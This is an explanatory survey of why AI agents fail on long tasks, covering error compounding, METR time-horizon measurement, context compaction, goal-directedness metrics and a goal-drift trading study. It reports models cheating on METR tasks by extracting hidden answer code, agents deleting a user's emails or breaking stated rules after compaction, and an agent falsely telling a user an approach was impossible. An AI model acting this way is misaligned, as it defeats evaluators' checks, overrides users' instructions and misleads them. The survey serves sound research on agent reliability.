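Agents can often undo their mistakes, but the formula counts every mistake as fatal. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, then notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors. Only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, so the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Repairing 95% of errors instead of 90% would double the number of steps.

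This assumes that checking does no harm. If the agent also spoils one correct step in every 1,000 while looking for errors, its horizon falls from 693 steps to about 350. Some mistakes are also irreversible. If one in five mistakes can't be undone, repairing all the others extends the agent's horizon at most fivefold.

An agent also needs some sign that it has made a mistake. A programming agent can run tests and read the error messages. Research cited in a survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that, without such outside evidence, asking a model to check its own reasoning does not reliably improve that reasoning. In the cloud-bill task, a failed transfer produces an error message straight away, but a block of reserved servers can stand idle for weeks before anyone notices the charge. By then, other decisions may depend on the mistake, which makes it harder to repair.

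### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy per step stays constant. Failures on ordinary long tasks may come from a bad plan or missing knowledge, so the researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge to ensure that any failure was in carrying out the steps. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

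The first experiment used models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

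The researchers also measured the accuracy of each turn separately, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on, either because the context was getting longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, they replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers.

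With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models handled long contexts better but were still prone to self-conditioning.

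When the researchers switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to earlier answers in their reasoning. Models without reasoning also improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

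Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because until then the model has no errors of its own to imitate. Self-conditioning therefore has no effect on *p*ᴴ, where a run is already lost at the first error. It matters for agents that can recover, because it makes them less reliable just when they have a mistake to fix. Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic tests of agents, including one that simulates online shopping. Laban and colleagues found a related problem, in which models kept relying on their own early wrong answers.

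Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, this means about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These models date from 2025, and the task is artificial, since an agent with tools could write a short program to add the numbers. But many steps in real work, such as judging whether a contract still matters, are hard to hand over to a program.

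### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of a task in human working time instead of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

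P(success at length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)ᵇ)

*T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that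 METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could affect the trend itself.

Horizons are hardest to measure for the strongest models. Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, often had to guess how long they would take a person, and was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

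Cheating makes the problem worse. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than it had in any other public model using the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends mostly on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
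|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

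Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. The update put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is a constant hazard rate, and it gives the agent a half-life like that of a radioactive atom:

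P(success at length *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

This is the formula *p*ᴴ with minutes in place of steps. It determines the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

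*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, whereas a constant hazard predicts 0.32, which would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Both models therefore failed more short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their 50% horizons.

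Differences between tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within each group, but across all the tasks the agent's 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The agent fails many short tasks from the first group but still completes many long ones from the second.

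GPT-5's results on individual tasks support this explanation. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts would all turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. An agent's failures at the same task are therefore strongly correlated, which limits the value of retrying. An agent that lacks the skill for a task, or misreads it the same way each time, will keep failing.

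Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between two-minute and half-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant, an agent that solved 95% of two-minute tasks would solve only 46% of half-hour ones. Fithian's result also means that extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

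The ratio of the two horizons depends on METR's choice of curve, which weakens it as evidence. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes that large would be more than enough to raise GPT-5's ratio to a third.

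Even a ratio of exactly a third would not show that an agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works. Recovery can lower the risk, for example once a programming agent has written tests that catch its later mistakes. Self-conditioning and the loss of earlier information from the context window can raise it. These effects could cancel out in the overall curve. Ord's formula is useful for estimating how much shorter a horizon becomes when a user needs high reliability, but not for identifying why agents fail.

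### Why a long horizon does not measure coherence

Chen and colleagues define coherence and time horizon separately, but describe loss of coherence as the failure that curves of declining performance are meant to measure. Those curves record whether the agent succeeded, and an agent can fail for reasons other than losing track of the goal. A task that takes a person eight hours may require a difficult insight and then very little work. An agent that has the insight immediately can finish in a few actions, with little chance to contradict itself.

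METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent needs some coherence to do this, but it can also improve its score by writing better code.

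The running-total test, by contrast, requires many dependent steps but very little skill. The two measures can show different gaps between the same two models. GPT-5 could carry out 5.7 times as many additions as Grok 4, but its 50% time horizon was only 1.25 times as long, at 137 minutes compared with 110. Neither test requires a model to keep a commitment to someone else or to adjust when a client's wishes change.

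METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and have clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. In follow-up studies, agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also warns that an agent's time horizon is closer to what a new employee could do in that time than to what someone familiar with the project could.

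Horizons inside AI companies appear to be much shorter than METR-style horizons. At an 80% success rate, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts METR-style horizons at 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from extrapolation, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index.

A more direct test of coherence would compare an agent's performance on a whole task with its performance on the parts. If an agent completes each of ten parts 95% of the time separately, it should complete all ten in sequence about 60% of the time if errors are independent. If it completes the sequence only 30% of the time, it is connecting the parts badly, perhaps because it forgets earlier decisions or builds on its own mistakes. If it succeeds 80% of the time, it is probably using later steps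 to correct earlier errors. Unlike a time horizon, this comparison would hold the agent's skill at each part roughly constant. It would still miss failures that appear only over very long periods, such as the collapse of some Vending-Bench runs after months of simulated business.

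## What an agent remembers during a long task

What an agent remembers depends on its harness as well as its model, so Chen and colleagues treat long-term memory as a property of the whole system. When the history of a task outgrows the context window, something has to go. Harnesses deal with this in several ways, often in combination:

| Method | What the model still sees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
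| Dropping the oldest messages (truncation) | Recent messages, word for word | The beginning, which may include the instruction |
| Clearing old tool results | What the agent did and wrote | What its earlier tool calls returned |
| Compaction by summary | What the summariser expects to matter | Exact wording, and anything the summariser leaves out |
| Notes by the agent | What the agent chose to write down | Details that did not seem important at the time |
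| External store, such as a log file | Whatever the agent looks up | Nothing for good, but the agent has to know to look |
| Keeping private reasoning | The plans and explanations behind earlier actions | Space for other things |

Truncation, which keeps only the most recent part of an agent's history, lowers success most on hard tasks. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna 168 tasks in simulated apps and kept the instruction in its context throughout. With its full history, the model completed 98% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. With truncation, it completed 96% of the easy tasks but 18.5% of the hard ones, and its average number of steps rose from 12 to 30. Across all tasks, it completed 84% with the full history, 77% with summaries and 53% with truncation.

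Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, compared several methods in one programming harness and found that none reliably beat an ordinary summary. Clearing old tool results worked about as well as summarising. Also saving the full history to a file didn't help, and on a test of reproducing research papers it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing the model's reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but had no such effect on Claude Opus 4.6. These scores come from only three papers, with two runs each. An external store can work well when the harness is built around it. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has a method that keeps the history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Its developers report that the method scored similarly on ARC-AGI-3 to Schema and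 another specialised harness, which used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens.

### Keeping or discarding private reasoning

OpenAI's July 2026 experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice of what an agent retains can matter. The official harness discarded private reasoning and dropped old messages. OpenAI found that the model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

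OpenAI first kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The model then spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI also replaced truncation with compaction. Together, the two changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

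OpenAI also used a newer programming interface and limited the conversation to 175,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes text) instead of 175,000 characters. It considers the two limits similar because most of the text is game grids, which take about one token per character. OpenAI gives no score for either memory setting alone, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both kinds of harness, at the same levels of reasoning effort:

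| Reasoning effort | Notes written by the model | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort, retained reasoning and compaction added 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. At medium effort, they added 60 points. The gain was probably smaller at maximum effort because a model that thinks longer at each turn can reconstruct more of what it has lost.

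The model, the games and the effort setting were the same in each pair of runs, so the gap must come from the harness or from chance. Chance is a poor explanation for such large gaps at every level, even though ARC Prize uses single runs instead of averages. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. It also doesn't show that the model forgot how to win, because the scoring penalises wasted actions heavily. An agent that completed every level using 26% more actions than the human baseline on each would also score about 63%.

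The gap may also be smaller for models with more practice at writing notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet of ARC Prize accepts that developers will use different settings, as long as they clearly report them and the cost.

### How an instruction disappears

In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete emails despite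 her repeated commands to stop. The explanation is Yue's own, and she was not sure it was complete. She had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary included the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

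Chen (2026) tested this on seven models in *Governance Decay*. Each of the nine tasks begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work follows, and then a request that would break the rule. Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 runs in total. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address.

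No model broke a rule when the full history was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when no rule had been stated. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, Chen also used a language model to check whether the rule was still in the compacted context. The agents broke the rule 38% of the time when it was missing and never when it was still there.

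A long history alone did not cause the failure. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it in 60% of runs after Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced violations to zero. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. On the five company-specific tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

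Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only six points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as deleting a live database. In a separate test, rules remained as effective as before when they were in the system message, which the harness did not summarise. The headline figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. As this limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

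Summaries can omit rules even when the summariser is asked to preserve them. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt for Codex, which asks for "constraints, or user preferences". Salle and colleagues used a similar request in a test where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, so 36% of the rules remained. If rules had continued to disappear at the initial rate, only 3% would have remained. Differences between models may partly explain why the loss slowed. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51. The missing rules did not explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

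Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which the next summary kept 81% of users' requirements. The summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building by reading its own files, whereas a warning not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of constraints, but they mostly used smaller models and inserted each constraint once, at the start of a long and often unrelated history.

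### Checking the summary and protecting the rules

Summaries can also contain instructions that nobody gave. Min and Chen examined summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which includes an instruction to list remaining tasks. By their estimate, up to 68% of the listed tasks had no basis in the apps' output or in the previous summary. These tasks may still be sensible, but in 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary included only the instruction to send the film list, so the agent sent every title it found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

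As a remedy, Min and Chen have another model check each entry and delete those without a source. Across two sets of tasks and two agent models, this improved the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The method can't restore a lost rule, because it only deletes entries. It also doesn't count the user's original instruction as a source, since the agent in their setup can still see it. In a harness that summarises the instruction too, the same check might delete a rule that the summary had recorded correctly.

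A more direct way to protect rules is to store them separately and put them back after each compaction. When Chen did this, using about 47 extra tokens, violations fell to zero in all seven models. In a separate test with three models, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. A forged message saying that the operator had replaced the rules still led to violations in 17% of runs. Labelling the stored rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this to 10%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a separate step to extract constraints from the conversation and preserved over 90% of them. Neither method can protect a rule that nobody stated, such as the need to keep the archive in the cloud-bill task.

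### Having information and using it

Agents can lose their own decisions as well as their instructions. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a session in which a user wanted to copy text from a programming agent without stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to do this, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

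The researchers replayed the session from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. They then compared three compaction methods, with 35 runs each. One was their own, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word and lets the agent search the rest of the history. With it, the agent kept to its decision about twice as often as with an ordinary summary or another popular method. These results come from a single session, chosen because compaction had already gone wrong in it.

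The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning. Even when it could not search that reasoning, it kept to the decision more often with the researchers' method than with the other two, so the visible record must have contained useful clues. After compaction, an agent has to infer its earlier intention from what it said and did, much as an outside observer would. Most agents that kept to the decision had recognised that intention before they returned to the relevant code, while those that tried to work it out again from the code often failed.

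An agent can have information available without using it. If its full history is in a file, it may never open the file, especially if nothing in its context indicates what is missing. Running out of context space does not explain every failure. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, agents' collapses did not follow the context window filling up.

One way to separate the two problems is to restore the missing information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In their inbox experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the rule in its context. The summary may have contributed to these deletions, because it was unchanged, and in at least one session the summary had misstated a request for suggestions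 as a task to delete emails.

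## Detecting which goal an agent pursues and whether it drifts

An agent that spends six weeks cutting a company's cloud bill leaves a long record of actions, and the company may want to use it to infer what the agent was trying to do. Methods for inferring people's goals are a starting point, but most of them pick the goal that best explains the behaviour, so they return an answer even for a system that acts at random. The company also needs to know how strong the evidence is that the agent was pursuing that goal, or any goal at all.

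### How well a goal predicts an agent's actions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It compares two ways of predicting an agent's actions. One assumes that the agent chooses at random, and the other that it pursues a particular goal with whatever degree of competence fits best:

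MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − ln(1/*N*) ) ]

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's action in situation *s*ₜ, *N* is the number of actions available, and π_β is the noisily rational policy for the goal, with β setting its competence. π_β is the most random (maximum-entropy) policy that achieves a given level of success, so using it means assuming as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and competence.

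Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average log probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random choice the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

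Scores add up over decisions. After ten such choices, the first mouse has a score of 1.9, so its record is typically about seven times as likely if it is seeking cheese as if it is moving at random. For the mouse that never misses, the ratio is 1,024. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as the mouse that never misses, because its movements are equally predictable from the cheese's location.

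If the observer has no goal in mind, an algorithm can search a large family of goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on an agent crossing a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for the agent's actual goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the real one did. Similarly, an agent that always lowers a bill by cutting storage looks as if its goal is to cut storage.

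The goal an observer infers depends on what the observer measures. An observer could perfectly predict any agent that doesn't act randomly by assigning it the goal of doing exactly what it did, so the observer has to look at outcomes instead of actions. As with people, two goals can also predict the same actions until the agent meets a new situation.

### Whether an agent uses the abilities it has

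A clumsy agent that does its best and a skilled one that hardly tries can get the same score on this measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been set:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*₁ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A model can score 1 on a task it does badly if it could not have done better.

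To estimate *R*₁, the researchers split a task into parts and tested the model on each. One task was to build the tallest tower it could from two of up to five blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height, then simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured just as carefully while building. If towers built from random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's real towers 16 cm, the model would score 0.5.

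All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement. Longer contexts did not explain the difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

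Calling this a lack of goal-directedness assumes that the models could combine the parts if they tried. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. But the models may also have been pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measuring. The models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also tried models that reason before acting, but these were hard to test because they often made up the environment's replies.

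### Looking inside the agent

An agent that heads the wrong way may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

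A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. The model made 97% of its moves correctly on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It was always correct in open grids and 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal's position rather than following a habit such as always heading right.

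Useless keys sometimes distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths. An indifferent agent would have picked it up about half the time, but the model did so in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt.

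Probes were trained to test how the model represented the grid. A probe is a small classifier that predicts information from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but was less precise about walls.

The researchers then worked out the shortest paths on these decoded grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is modest. With only four directions to choose from, a wrong move will often be right on some other grid. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves (87%) than the decoded grid did (82.5%). The decoded grids did better when the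 researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% by chance. It predicted longer sequences better before the model reasoned, when it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. Reading a plan from a model does not show that the model acts on it. Altering a single layer at the points where the map probes had read the activations did not change the model's choices, and only altering all the layers together had an effect.

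### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goals cannot be measured as a property of the agent itself. Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and may want it now or for later. An observer has to choose among such descriptions before measuring anything, so in their view the result describes how well the observer's framework fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse.

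The measurements do depend on that choice, but two observers who test for the same goal in the same environment should still get the same score, just as two people who use the same frame of reference measure the same speed. Observers can also use experiments to choose between descriptions. Removing the door in the grid world, for example, showed that the model's attraction to the key did not depend entirely on the key being useful. But some pairs of goals fit all possible behaviour equally well, so no experiment can distinguish them.

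Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that watch each other before moving. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This seriously limits where anyone can use the measure, but a quantity that is hard to compute may still be objective.

Their objection to reading goals from inside a network rests partly on an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. One explanation is that very different weights can produce the same behaviour, which would make it hard to build a single goal detector for all networks. Arghal and colleagues had more success because they examined activations within one model. But that model's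 prompt already included the goal's position, so finding it in the activations shows that the model represented the goal square but doesn't show that it was trying to get there.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Tests of goal drift are a good example. Goal drift is an unauthorised change, during a task, in the goal that an agent's actions serve. To test for it, researchers assign the agent a goal, choose a rival goal and design the task so that no action serves both. They then only need to find out which of the two goals the agent's actions serve and whether that changes.

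### A stock-trading test of drift

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (a model's standing instructions) set the agent's goal, which was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received growth forecasts for a list of stocks, could look up the companies' emissions, and decided what to buy and sell. The profitable stocks all had high emissions, so the agent had to choose between the goals.

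In some runs, the agent came under pressure to change course. It read complaints from investors and news that rival funds were doing better, and colleagues distracted it with unrelated questions. If it began to drift, it read articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

In other runs, the system prompt gave the agent a temporary goal of maximising profit until the fund reached $5 billion, after which it had to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund reached the target. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed, with or without added pressure.

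They used two scores, both measured against a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If it invested 80% that way in the baseline and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2. ψ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that the agent should have sold. An agent that buys only low-emission stocks but keeps all its old oil shares would score zero for action and high for inaction.

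| Model | Profit goal under pressure, drift through action | Switching from profit to emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 0.9 | No drift through action in 240 runs; 0.72 through inaction after 64 quarters with pressure |
| GPT-4o | Over 0.9 | Drift increased with the length of the profit phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones |
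| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

Pressure produced less drift when emissions were the only goal, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37. These scores and those in the table's middle column come from runs with a plain statement of the goal. Drift under pressure alone nearly disappeared when the agent was told to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other. Some of the measured drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction, since a manager told to maximise profits might still give some weight to pollution. But a score above 0.9 is too high to explain as a compromise.

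The runs with a temporary goal used the stricter wording, and agents still drifted. The longest profit phases averaged about 91,000 tokens, which fitted within every model's context window, so the agents had not lost their instructions through compaction. Arike and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adherence in their hardest setting as nearly perfect. That description fits its purchases, but in some runs it failed to sell what it held. When asked at the end to state its goal, Sonnet always named the right one, even in those runs.

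### Why agents drift

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift after a temporary goal. To test whether the agent drifted because the instruction had become too distant in the text, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless token. Most drift scores fell substantially. To test whether a longer profit phase increased drift by leaving a more complicated portfolio, they kept the portfolio but removed everything except the system prompt from the agent's context. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the profit phase.

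Neither length alone nor the portfolio alone therefore caused much drift. Both experiments removed the record of the agent buying profitable stocks quarter after quarter, so the low drift suggests that the agents had been copying their own past behaviour. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies and actions with a nonsense sentence. The more often this sentence appeared, the worse the agents did at returning to their goal. The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to do worst here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

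Copying would also explain why agents resisted pressure better than they switched goals. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did last quarter, but one that has to switch must act differently from every example in its context. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which also suggests copying.

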